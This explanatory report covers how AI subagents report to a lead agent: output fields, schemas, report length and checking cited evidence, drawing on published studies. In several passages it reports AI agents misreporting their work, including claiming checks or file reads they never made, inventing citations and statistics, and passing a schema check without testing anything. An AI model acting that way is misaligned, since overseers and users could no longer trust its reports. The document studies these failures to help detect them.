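# What AI subagents should report back, and how to resolve conflicts between their reports

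## What is a subagent, and why does so much depend on its report?

A subagent is a running copy of a language model that does one part of a larger task for another running copy and sends back a short written report. By the summer of 2025, several AI companies had products that ran many copies of a model on one problem. The examples in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) include Anthropic's Claude Research and Claude Code, and Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task in parallel.

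A language model works only from the text in front of it, called its context. Every model has a maximum context length, its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model instance is one run of a model with one context. The same model can run as many instances at once, and no instance has access to another's context unless software passes the text across. An instance becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools. In a tool call, the model writes a request, such as a web search or a command to run on a computer. The software executes the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then decides what to do next.

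Long tasks fill an agent's context with every file it reads and every tangent it explores, which slows the agent and raises its cost, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains. One remedy is for a lead agent (also called the orchestrator or main agent) to split the task and assign each part to a subagent in a message called the brief. The subagent starts in a fresh context that contains the brief, makes its own tool calls, and finishes by writing a report. The software then places that report in the lead agent's context, much as it would a search result.

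### One question from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system of this kind, the Research feature of its assistant Claude. Suppose a user asks for all the board members of the companies in the information technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then writes the briefs and starts the subagents, usually three to five at once. Each subagent searches the web, considers after each result what is still missing, and adjusts its next search. When it has enough, it returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more subagents. Once it judges the material sufficient, the system passes everything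 to a separate CitationAgent, which searches the documents and the draft for the passages that support each claim. The user then receives the answer with its citations.

A subagent's work depends heavily on its brief. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. The engineers then set rules to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They also required each brief to state an objective, the limits of the task, the tools and sources to use, and the form of the answer.

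The lead agent in that system waits while its subagents work. It cannot redirect a subagent that has misread its brief, and the subagents cannot coordinate with each other. The lead agent cannot notice a mistake until the report arrives.

On an internal evaluation, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents (a smaller model) did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. Those models are now well out of date. Compared with an ordinary chat, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Its engineers concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. So the 90.2% gain does not establish that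 dividing the work beats giving one agent the same number of tokens, although a single agent may be unable to use that many because its context fills up first.

### What passes between the two contexts

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, set out the arrangement formally. They trained a language model to delegate research tasks, and their notation makes it plain how narrow the connection is. An agent receives a question q. At each step t it has a thought τₜ, takes an action aₜ (a tool call) and receives an observation oₜ, the result of the call. It chooses each thought and action on the basis of q and the history of all earlier steps. One of the available actions is to call a subagent with a brief b. The call sets off a second history, which belongs to the subagent:

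H′ = (b, (τ′₀, a′₀, o′₀), …, (τ′ₙ, a′ₙ, o′ₙ), r)

The subagent works from b alone and cannot see the lead agent's history. The last element, r, is its report. For the lead agent, the result of the whole call is

oₜ = r

and the steps in the middle of H′ never enter its context. Whatever the lead agent does next therefore depends on the subagent's work only through r. Two investigations that end in the same report are the same to the lead agent, however different they were.

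Suppose a company will move its payments service to a new database only if the database supports encrypted backups. The company's lead agent asks two subagents whether the database supports them. One reports that it does, and the other that it does not.

Suppose the favourable report consists of one sentence: "The database supports encrypted backups." The subagent may have read the manual for the version the company intends to buy. It may have read a blog post about a more expensive edition, or failed to open the manual and answered from what the model learned in training. In each case r is the same sentence. If the subagent noticed that the feature needs a separate licence and left that out, the lead agent has no trace of it. (Subagents also sometimes report checks they never made, which is a separate problem from leaving things out.)

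Subagents are meant to leave things out of their reports. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a customer support agent that needs to know about an order. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, and the subagent that reads it passes on only the 50 to 100 that the support agent needs. But a subagent has to judge what the lead agent needs from its brief alone, without knowing what the other subagents have found. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that also affects the architecture subagent's work. The finding has to go through the lead agent, which must recognise that it matters to the architecture subagent and pass it on. After several such handoffs, critical details are often lost.

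The brief similarly limits what the subagent knows about the task. Lan and colleagues observed that a subagent with a bare instruction tends to search aimlessly or reinvestigate what the lead agent has already confirmed. They therefore made the lead agent write as if to a new colleague, explaining why the subtask matters, what it has already established, what remains uncertain and which approaches it has ruled out. Commercial products give the subagent a little more than the brief. According to Anthropic's documentation, for instance, built-in subagents in Claude Code inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. These rules give the subagent some information about its situation, but they don't give the lead agent another way to see the subagent's work.

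Lan and colleagues also conclude that only the lead agent can judge whether one finding fits with the rest, because only it sees all the reports. If it trusts every report without scrutiny, errors accumulate. In their system, the subagents gather evidence and test hypotheses, while the lead agent chooses the direction of the research and decides between conflicting reports. Because the lead agent has to make these decisions from the reports, Lan and colleagues require subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion.

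### When delegation is worth its cost

According to Anthropic's guide, a multi-agent system uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens come from repeating context in each agent, passing messages between agents and writing summaries. The guide recommends using multiple agents in three situations: when irrelevant material would crowd the lead agent's context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when one agent has so many tools or such conflicting instructions that it chooses badly. A subagent protects the lead agent's context best when the subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them useless to the main task, and the brief can state clearly what to extract. It makes more sense for the lead agent to do a shallow lookup itself, and Lan and colleagues include that exception in their instructions.

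Speed is a weaker reason to use subagents than it first appears. In the 2025 Research system, running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, but the comparison was with Anthropic's own earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. The later guide warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computation. It describes the benefit of parallel agents as thoroughness.

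How the lead agent divides the work also matters. Market trends in Asia and in Europe can be researched as separate subtasks because neither needs the other's context. Planning, writing and testing the same piece of software share too much context to separate well. When Anthropic tried specialised agents for those roles, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

*SearchSwarm* suggests that delegation works about as well as another way of keeping a model's context small. Its best score, 68.1 on BrowseComp, came from the model that Lan and colleagues trained. The model they started from scored 43.4, but it had no method of managing its context, and the new model had extra training as well as subagents, so the gain can't be credited to delegation alone. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of similar size that Lan and colleagues group with systems that trim or condense their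 own history, scored 67.9. Lan and colleagues describe their own method as context management by a single model, since every subagent is the same model in a fresh context.

### The case against

The day before Anthropic published its account of the Research system, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that developers should avoid such designs by default. Yan imagines a lead agent asked to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent misunderstands its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the lead agent has to combine the two. Yan argues that sending every subagent the original request would not be enough, because in a real system the request comes out of a long conversation, and any detail of that conversation could change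 what the task means. Yan therefore recommends that agents share their full histories. Even then, two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, such as which visual style to use, and those choices clash.

Yan prefers a single agent with one continuous context. For tasks too long to fit, he suggests using another model to condense the history into key details and decisions. He admits that this is hard to get right, and a condensed history can leave out the wrong thing just as a report can. He objects less to subagents that only answer questions. Claude Code mostly used its subagents this way at the time, and Yan thought this sensible because it kept the investigation out of the main agent's history. He worried that several subagents running in parallel might give conflicting answers.

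Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still objects to several agents writing code in parallel, but he reports that a narrower class of designs works, in which extra agents contribute information or criticism while a single agent makes the changes. Cognition reports that its own reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin, its coding agent, proposes, and that about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer did best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand, which fits poorly with the 2025 advice to share everything. Yan attributes this partly to the shorter context and partly to the reviewer's freedom to question the coding agent's assumptions. The problems he still considers open all concern communication, such as how a subagent can report a discovery that should change what the other subagents are doing.

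Anthropic has also become more cautious about subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026), published in October, advises large companies to fold many of their subagents back into one agent. Such companies tend to give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart. In Anthropic's comparisons across several business customers, a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them often gave better results than subagents, and often at lower cost and with less delay. The Japanese edition, *エージェントの構築* (2026), adds that one customer's single agent ran about twice as fast. It says a single agent gives better answers because it has seen the result of every step and can connect those results, rather than working from subagents' summaries.

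The evidence for this advice is thin. Anthropic does not name the customers, and its article promotes its own migration kit, as the German trade journalist Patrick Cornelißen also points out in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). He highlights one case from the article in which folding did harm. A support agent became faster, but it began to answer a question about a delivery date itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist as before. He also mentions a test by the evaluation company Vals AI that found little improvement from teams of agents at much higher cost. Anthropic still recommends subagents where a full context measurably harms a single agent, where tasks need to run in parallel in disposable contexts, and where a single agent struggles with its tools or with contradictory instructions.

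The question about encrypted backups is the kind of task both companies still accept giving to subagents. Answering it may take a lot of reading in manuals and release notes, the answer is short, and neither subagent changes anything the other depends on. But if each subagent returns only its answer, the lead agent has a yes and a no and can't choose between them without redoing the work.

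## What should the lead agent ask a subagent to return?

If the lead agent's briefs ask for more than an answer, it won't be left with only a yes from one subagent and a no from another. The brief's output specification defines what the report must contain and in what form. It should include only fields that affect what the lead agent decides when the report arrives, such as whether to accept a claim, check it, send out another subagent or stop.

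### Eight fields and the decisions they serve

The specification below combines requirements from several published systems. It adds a numerical confidence and a record of where the subagent departed from its brief, which those systems' standard instructions leave out.

| Field | What the subagent writes | What the lead agent decides with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A direct reply to the question in the brief, which may be "could not establish" | Whether it can go on to the next step |
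| Claims | Each factual statement by itself | Which statements to accept, check or drop |
| Evidence | The source, passage, command output or test result behind each claim | Whether to accept a claim without repeating the work, and where to look if not |
| Confidence | A probability for each claim | Which claims to check first |
| Coverage | What the subagent examined, what it did not, and why | Whether to send another subagent, and where |
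| Rejected alternatives | Other answers it considered, with the reason against each | Which answer to reconsider if new evidence turns up |
| Departures | Any change it made to the question, sources or method in the brief | Whether the result still answers the question assigned |
| Status | Complete, partial, failed or blocked | Whether to continue, extend the work, retry or remove an obstacle |

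A run that Lan and colleagues print in full shows why subagents should report each claim separately. The question gives seven clues to an Australian motorway, including that its lead construction consortium had earlier built the first section of a national rail upgrade. Three subagents worked on different clues, and all three named the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The lead agent then compared the companies and found that a joint venture of BMD Constructions and Fulton Hogan had built the rail section, while the motorway's consortium consisted of Fulton Hogan and two other firms. It sent out two more subagents, one to check how the contractors were related and one to check the state premier's funding commitment. If the subagents had reported only that the motorway matched the clues, the lead agent would have had no company names to compare.

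The same run shows why it helps to report rejected alternatives along with the reasons for rejecting them. Its final answer rules out the M12 motorway in New South Wales partly because that road opened only in March 2026. If the date turned out to be wrong, the lead agent would know to reconsider the M12. Without the reason, it would have to start the search again.

Evidence lets the lead agent check one claim without repeating the whole investigation. Lan and colleagues counted the lead agent's tool calls on GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The subagents mostly searched, but 26.4% of the lead agent's calls opened a web page and 11.1% ran a search, because it tended to follow the links in its subagents' reports.

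The coverage record shows whether a subagent looked for something and found nothing, or didn't look. A report that mentions no licence fee could mean either, and the lead agent should follow up only if the subagent didn't look. (Whether subagents fill in this record truthfully is a separate question.) A subagent should also report any departure from its instructions, even if it left no gap. For example, if it can't open the vendor's documentation, it may answer from a reseller's summary instead. The answer may well be right, but the lead agent asked what the vendor documents, so it needs to know that the subagent used another source.

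The lead agent should react differently to each of the four values of the status field. "Complete" means the subagent did everything the brief asked, even if it found that nobody has published the fact. "Partial" means it finished some of the work, and "failed" means it tried and has no usable result. "Blocked" means it needs something it can't get by itself, such as a password. Retrying may help after a failure but won't help a blocked subagent.

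A subagent doesn't always have information about its own status, or a reason to report it. In Lan and colleagues' system, a subagent that exceeds its 64,000-token context must write its final answer immediately. On BrowseComp, an unusually large number of subagents reached a 50-turn limit. The report instructions don't require a subagent to mention that it reached a limit, so the lead agent may be unable to tell a rushed report from a finished one.

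Software can fill in such facts itself. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* documents how an agent program named Hermes does this. If the user stops a subagent midway, Hermes marks its result "interrupted" and returns the partial output. If the program running a subagent disappears, Hermes records the outcome as unknown, because it can't confirm whether the subagent's actions outside the program took effect. Hermes also stops any background process that a subagent leaves running, unless the subagent has handed it over, and lists the stopped processes in the result. The lead agent can then see that a monitoring process has stopped, even if the subagent reported that it was still running.

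### The two reports on encrypted backups

Suppose the company's lead agent had asked both subagents, "Does the database support encrypted backups?", and had required all eight fields. The reports might look like this:

| Field | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | No |
| Claims | The database supports encrypted backups. | The database does not support encrypted backups. |
| Evidence | Release notes for version 4.2 | Manual for the community edition, version 4.1 |
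| Confidence | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Coverage | Examined the release notes. Did not check which editions include the feature. | Examined the manual. Did not check the release notes. |
| Rejected alternatives | None | None |
| Departures | None | None |
| Status | Complete | Complete |

Release notes list the changes in a new version of a program, and a community edition is usually the free version a vendor offers alongside its paid ones. The lead agent still has a contradiction, but it now has two documents to open. It can also see that each subagent left something unchecked that the other's source bears on. The gap between 0.85 and 0.70 doesn't resolve the contradiction, because neither number shows what the subagent left unread.

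A good output specification can't make up for a vague question. Both subagents could honestly report "complete" because the brief named no version or edition. If the lead agent had asked about the exact product the company means to buy, B would have had to explain why a manual for version 4.1 answered the question, and A would have had to find out about editions or report "partial".

### Specifications in use

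Lan and colleagues give their subagents the most detailed instructions of those compared here. The report must make sense to a reader who has seen none of the subagent's work, so it may not refer to anything "as discussed". The source cited for each important conclusion must state or directly entail it. If the subagent read only a search engine's extract from a page, it must say so. When several answers remained possible, the subagent must set them side by side with the evidence for and against each. When sources disagree on a relevant fact, it must name both sides, say which it prefers and explain why. These rules cover the answer, the evidence and the rejected alternatives, and they require uncertainty to be expressed in words rather than as a number. They don't require a status, a list of what the subagent examined, or departures from the brief.

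These instructions let a subagent either drop a claim it can't support or flag the gap, and a general instruction tells it to say less rather than include something incorrect. This may work against the lead agent, because dropping a doubtful claim keeps the report accurate but removes the lead agent's only hint that there was something to investigate. If subagent A had suspected that only a paid edition encrypts backups but couldn't confirm it, leaving that out would have been worse than flagging it. For decisive facts, the specification should require subagents to flag claims they can't support rather than drop them.

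Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. Lan and colleagues print a sample report whose instructions require a source for every date and factual claim. Most of its statements have one, but a summary table near the end gives October 2018 as the date of the rail contract without a source, and that date appears nowhere else in the report.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models delegate, using 166 workplace tasks such as managing courses, analysing company data and preparing presentations. Its instructions tell the lead agent to rely on a subagent's output when that output satisfies its "return contract", meaning the agreed contents of the report. One version of the instructions requires the lead agent to preserve facts, file locations, the origin of each fact and the results of any checks without silently changing them. The subagents' own standing instructions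 are much looser. Subagents that gather information must return "concise, structured findings" such as tables and key values, and those that produce files must return a summary and the location of each file. The lead agent therefore has to write the rest of the contract into every brief.

Ding and colleagues wrote a model solution for one task, a plan that shows a complete contract. A doctoral student wants a survey of five papers on language models, and five subagents read one paper each. Every brief contains the paper's exact identifier and title, and every subagent returns the same record: the identifier, the source of each fact, the number of sections in the paper, and whether anything was missing or contradictory. The lead agent then checks that each of the five identifiers appears exactly once. If the tools can't read the papers, the plan requires the lead agent to stop before delegating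 and report which capability is missing, rather than invent the papers' methods and findings.

Companies that sell or publish agent software mostly let the developer decide what a subagent reports. Nous Research's software has subagents summarise by default what they did, what they found, which files they changed and what problems they ran into. LangChain's toolkit for building agents passes on the subagent's last message unless the developer specifies a format, and LangChain advises developers to ask for summaries rather than raw data.

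Anthropic used a language model to grade research results on factual accuracy, whether the cited sources matched the claims, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. None of these criteria gave a report credit for admitting a gap. Developers who tune their instructions against a list like this have little reason to notice when the coverage record disappears from reports.

### How much do specifications improve results?

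In the closest thing to a direct test, Lan and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 200 questions from BrowseComp under three conditions. It scored 47.7 with an existing research framework and no subagents, 50.0 when they added a tool for calling subagents and described only the tool's inputs, and 57.7 with their full set of rules for the lead agent and subagents.

The first step adds fewer than five correct answers out of 200, which could easily be chance. The second adds about 15, which suggests that a model needs guidance to benefit from delegation. But the test does not isolate the effect of the reporting rules. The full set also included instructions to delegate more and write fuller briefs, and the model did call subagents significantly more often. The whole gain could have come from better briefs or more searching. Measuring what the reporting rules contribute would require holding the briefs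 and the amount of delegation constant and changing only the reports.

The results of Ding and colleagues give less encouragement. In one experiment they handed the lead agent a model plan for each task, of the kind they wrote for the literature survey. They measured the benefit as

U = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ is the success rate of a single agent and s₂ the success rate with subagents on the same tasks, so that 0.5 means no difference. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the plans closely and scored 0.496. Good plans, with detailed instructions about what to return, made the work take fewer steps but did not make it succeed more often. This was one model, and the plans changed the division of labour as well as the reports, so the result doesn't show that the return contracts were useless. It does count against the idea that a detailed specification is enough by itself.

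Ding and colleagues' study of individual cases suggests where better reports could help. Across eight models, they found 124 cases in which a model solved a task alone but failed it in the version with specialised subagents. They attribute more than half of these to a subagent's failure or unchecked output spreading into the rest of the work. The problem was worst for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it accounted for 33 of 45 cases, compared with 14 of 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. The instructions in this version told the lead agent to trust any output that satisfied its return contract, and nobody has tested whether more sceptical wording would have prevented the failures. In another 130 cases, the model succeeded only in the version with subagents, although in some of these it never called one.

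An earlier and often-cited study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, seems to give specification a much larger role, but the label on its largest group of failures is misleading. They examined records of failed runs from several multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. The largest group, with around 40% of failures, is labelled "specification issues", but that share does not measure how many failures better specifications would prevent. The group includes agents that disobeyed a clear instruction, repeated steps they had already taken, lost track of the conversation or did not know when to stop. A better brief might prevent some of these failures, but in others the model did not follow the brief it had. Cases in which one agent withheld information that another needed, which a reporting rule could address more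 directly, belong to a different group.

### Fixed fields or free prose?

A lead agent can ask for its eight fields in ordinary prose or require them to follow a fixed schema, which specifies the fields a report must have and the type of value each may hold. Reports that follow a schema usually use JSON, a text format of named fields and values that programs can read.

In Hermes, the subagent sees the schema at the start, together with an instruction to return only the JSON. Software checks the report against the schema. If the report doesn't fit, the subagent gets a list of the errors and one chance to correct them. The lead agent then receives the report, marked to show whether it passed. If the second attempt fails, Nous Research keeps the subagent's text and labels it as unvalidated, since repeating the task might take an hour. LangChain states that with a schema the lead agent always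 gets JSON that fits it, but if the subagent's model refuses the task, LangChain's software sends the lead agent a short notice of the refusal instead.

Such a check always catches a missing field, which a lead agent might overlook when reading prose. Once it confirms that all five records in the literature survey have an identifier field, a few more lines of code can confirm that no paper is missing or duplicated.

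Fixed formats may reduce accuracy, though researchers disagreed about this in 2024. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared models answering freely with models required to use formats such as JSON. On reasoning problems, the models did worse under format restrictions, and stricter restrictions generally did more harm. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of labels, a strict format sometimes helped. Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for structured output, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because the prompts for the two conditions differed. When he repeated the reasoning tests on one of the models with better-matched prompts, the structured answers did at least as well as the free ones. His company had an interest in the result, but that doesn't weaken his objection to the prompts.

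In one test by Tam, Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in its JSON. Language models write from left to right, so it had committed to an answer before it wrote any reasoning. Whichever side is right, a schema for subagents should therefore put evidence and coverage first and the answer last. The lead agent's software can reorder the fields afterwards.

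The loss is probably smaller for subagents than for the models in that dispute. Those models had to solve the problem and fill in the format in one reply, while a subagent does most of its reasoning between tool calls, before it starts on the report. The models are also two years old, which is another reason to expect a smaller loss today. This still needs testing on current subagents.

The more serious weakness is that a schema checks only the form of a report. Nous Research gives the example of a subagent that has to check which of three web addresses respond properly. The schema requires two lists, "healthy" and "failing". A subagent would pass if it tested nothing and returned two empty lists, or if it tested two addresses and put the third under "failing" because there was nowhere else to put it. A required confidence field has the same defect, because the subagent must enter a number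 even if it has no basis for one. The remedy is to let every required field accept answers such as "not checked" or "no basis for an estimate", and to add a third list for untested addresses.

Nous Research also recommends requiring only the fields that the developer will read. That is sensible for routine work, but the coverage record may go unread for weeks until two reports disagree, when it becomes the most useful part of both. The lead agent should always require it for a decisive fact such as the encrypted backups.

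A prose report can include information that nobody thought to ask for. In the motorway example, the lead agent asked a subagent which company led each consortium. The subagent also reported that some sources dated an early contract to January 2023, while another dated it to May 2023. A schema with a single date field would have forced it to pick one date and leave out the disagreement. The discrepancy did not matter in that case, but the payments company needs to know about the same kind of discrepancy between two versions of a product.

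A mixed format avoids most of these problems. Status, confidence, sources and the list of unchecked items can go into fixed fields, where software can confirm that they are present. The answer and the reasons for it can stay in prose, and an open field can hold anything unexpected.

### How long should a report be?

Every report stays in the lead agent's context, and the model processes it again at each later step. If ten subagents return 3,000 tokens each, writing the reports costs 30 cents and the first reading costs 6 cents, at the prices Ding and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 5. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so rereading all ten reports at each of 30 later steps adds about 18 cents, for a total of about 54 cents.

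The lead agent's context window is the tighter limit. Those reports take up 30,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the lead agent's 128,000-token window in both *MS-Eval* and Lan and colleagues' system. If each subagent returned its full 64,000-token history instead, two histories would fill the window.

Short reports can make a task take more steps. In one *MS-Eval* task about teaching assistants' workload, GPT-5.6 Sol sent a subagent to collect the data. The subagent took only a few steps and returned a heavily compressed summary. Other subagents used the summary to build a spreadsheet, a Notion page and emails, and none of them flagged a problem with it. The task failed after 41 steps, counting only the slowest subagent wherever several ran at once. The same model working alone had solved it in 21. A longer report might not have saved the task, because the subagent could not report data it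 had never looked at. But a line stating which records it had examined would have given the lead agent a reason to stop.

Lead agents can keep the detail available without reading all of it. Anthropic recommends that subagents save large results, such as code or data, to files and return only a reference. This also prevents the small distortions that build up as successive agents retell the same material. LangChain gives similar advice for large data. But a file helps only if the lead agent opens it, and the lead agent will use the short report to decide whether to do that. The short report therefore has to include any warning signs, such as unchecked items, contradictions and departures from the brief. Subagents can move long quotations, search histories and raw output to the file.

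For a simple lookup, an answer and a source are usually enough, and asking for eight fields would take more work than the lookup itself. The full specification is worth requesting when the lead agent will act on the answer and can't easily undo the action. In the payments example, each report is perhaps 100 tokens longer than the bare answer, but a wrong choice could leave the company's payment records in unencrypted backups.

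## How can the lead agent check the evidence in a report?

A report's evidence field lists the document a subagent relied on for each claim, but that document may not support the claim. Subagent A cited the release notes for version 4.2, and those notes might confirm its claim, qualify it or not mention backups at all. The lead agent has to compare the source with the claim, and it needs a standard for doing so.

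### When does a source support a claim?

A source supports a claim if a passage in it states the claim or entails it without further assumptions. Lan and colleagues use this standard in their citation rules, so they don't count a passage that is only on the same topic, supports a different claim nearby, or requires a substantial inference to reach the claim.

Suppose the release notes contain the sentence "Version 4.2 adds encryption for backups." That supports the claim that version 4.2 can encrypt backups. It doesn't support the claim that the edition the company plans to buy can encrypt them, because the sentence names no edition. It also doesn't support the claim that the database encrypts every backup, since an administrator may have to switch the feature on.

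Lan and colleagues also tell their agents that an invalid citation is "strictly worse than none". A lead agent can see that an uncited claim has no support and treat it with suspicion, but a bad citation makes the claim look as if someone has already checked it. Their rules for the lead agent's final answer also cover vague wording. If the lead agent writes that a claim is "consistent with" a source, it must immediately say what the source leaves out.

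Researchers differ on how much support a source must give a claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1, and grades each source separately when a claim cites several. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient and passes a claim if the source supports it or is merely consistent with it. When a decisive fact has only partial support, the lead agent should narrow the claim to what the cited passage supports and treat the rest as unchecked.

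### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist. | The subagent cites a "Backup Encryption Guide" that the vendor never published. | Try the address and search for the title. |
| The source exists, but the subagent never opened it. | The subagent cites the manual's chapter on backups from memory. | Compare the citation with the log of pages the subagent opened. |
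| The source is on the topic but does not support the claim. | The cited page describes encryption of the live database and does not mention backups. | Read the cited passage against the claim. |
| The source supports the claim but is wrong. | A reseller's chart lists encrypted backups for an edition that lacks them. | Consult a more authoritative or independent source. |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial models and research agents invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. Between 5% and 18% of cited addresses did not open. These include real pages that have since disappeared, so a dead link doesn't prove that the subagent made up the source. When the models had a tool for testing addresses, the share that did not open fell below 1%.

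The lead agent can't tell from a report whether the subagent opened a source it cites. Checking the source may not help either, because the subagent may have guessed its contents correctly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. The software that runs the agents can detect this because it has a log of every tool call. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used such logs to list the addresses each system had retrieved, then discarded any citation not on the list.

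Bad citations are harder to catch when the source is on topic but doesn't support the claim, because the link works and the page looks right. In TrajectoryKit, one of the three research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, the lead agent repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

Comparing a claim with its source won't catch an error that the claim repeats from the source. A second subagent's report doesn't help if it cites the same reseller's chart, since both reports then rely on one source. When two subagents have good citations for opposite answers, the lead agent needs a way to weigh the sources, which is a separate problem.

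### What makes an evidence item cheap to check?

For a claim taken from a document, an evidence item needs the address, the exact passage, the date or version, and a note of whether the subagent opened the page or only saw it in search results. The address should lead to the relevant section, or the lead agent may have to search a whole manual. With the version, the lead agent would have seen at once that subagents A and B were reading about different releases. The note matters because a search engine's extract may omit the sentence that limits the claim. Lan and colleagues allow a subagent to cite an extract only if it states the claim. If the extract only suggests the claim, the subagent must open the page.

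The exact passage is the most useful of the four. A program can search the page for the quoted words before the lead agent uses any tokens to interpret them. Hirsch and colleagues' grading software first rejects any passage that does not appear word for word in the source, then has a model judge whether the remaining passages support the claim. A program should also save a copy of each page as the subagent saw it, since web pages change and some are behind paywalls.

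Quotation also protects against paraphrasing errors. In AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system, subagents called researchers write notes for the lead agent from material collected by a search component. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 70.8% of about 200 sentences sampled from these notes. Only 3.8% of the verbatim extracts from web pages failed, each because it had been cut off from context it needed. The comparison favours the extracts, which could fail only in that way, while notes could also fail by dropping a citation. But 79% of the faulty sentences, more than half of all those sampled, contained something the researcher's material did not fully support.

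Paraphrase is less risky when it covers a single document. MS-Agent, another of the systems, had mistakes in 0.9% of its single-document summaries. AI-Q's search component summarized all the documents found for a query together, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences had mistakes. The two systems ran different models, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the safest evidence item quotes one document. The subagent can combine documents in its answer, and the lead agent can then check that answer against the quotations.

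For a claim about code or data, the subagent should report the command it ran, the exit code and the output. The exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes, and zero normally means it met no error. The lead agent can use the command to repeat the test, but it also needs the output because some test programs return zero even when they found no tests to run. If a subagent creates a backup on a trial copy of the database and the command returns zero, that shows the backup finished but doesn't show that it is encrypted. Better evidence of encryption would be the output of a second command that tries to read the backup without the key and fails.

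*ProCARE* (2026) describes software that automates studies of real-world data and makes a record of this kind a condition for including a claim. For each claim q, the software writes a certificate

e = ⟨o, c, z, φ, a⟩

where o is a result such as a table, c is the part of the code that ran, z is the field or method used, φ is the matching entry in a profile of the data, and a is an optional assumption or limitation. It then applies two tests:

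Admit(q) = 1 if Trace(q, e) = 1 and Policy(q) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The trace test checks whether the evidence in the certificate exists and supports the claim. The policy test checks whether the claim is worded more strongly than that kind of evidence allows. For example, a purely descriptive analysis may support the claim that two things occur together, but not that one causes the other. If a claim fails either test, the software removes it or rewrites it as a limitation.

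The lead agent must treat any text quoted in a report as data, never as an instruction. *CompareDR* (2026) includes the same rule in the prompts for its grading model.

### How often do citations support their claims?

Published figures on research agents' citations range from 7% to 94%, partly because the studies count different things. The highest come from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 test of 100 doctoral-level research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

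Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its citation and downloaded the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The share of citations that supported their claims was lower, from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the faulty citations led to a real page on the right subject, so a lead agent will miss them if it checks only that the link works and the page is on topic.

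Some of these failures may come from the method. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, although it may have belonged only to the last one. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, a small number for a study that covered thousands of citations.

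They also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims was 78.6% with a limit of 2 calls, 45.9% with 10, and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links and the relevance of the cited pages stayed almost as good throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. Another possible explanation is that longer searches lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either explanation is a reason to give each subagent a narrow question, but the study didn't test whether splitting a long search among subagents keeps the citations accurate.

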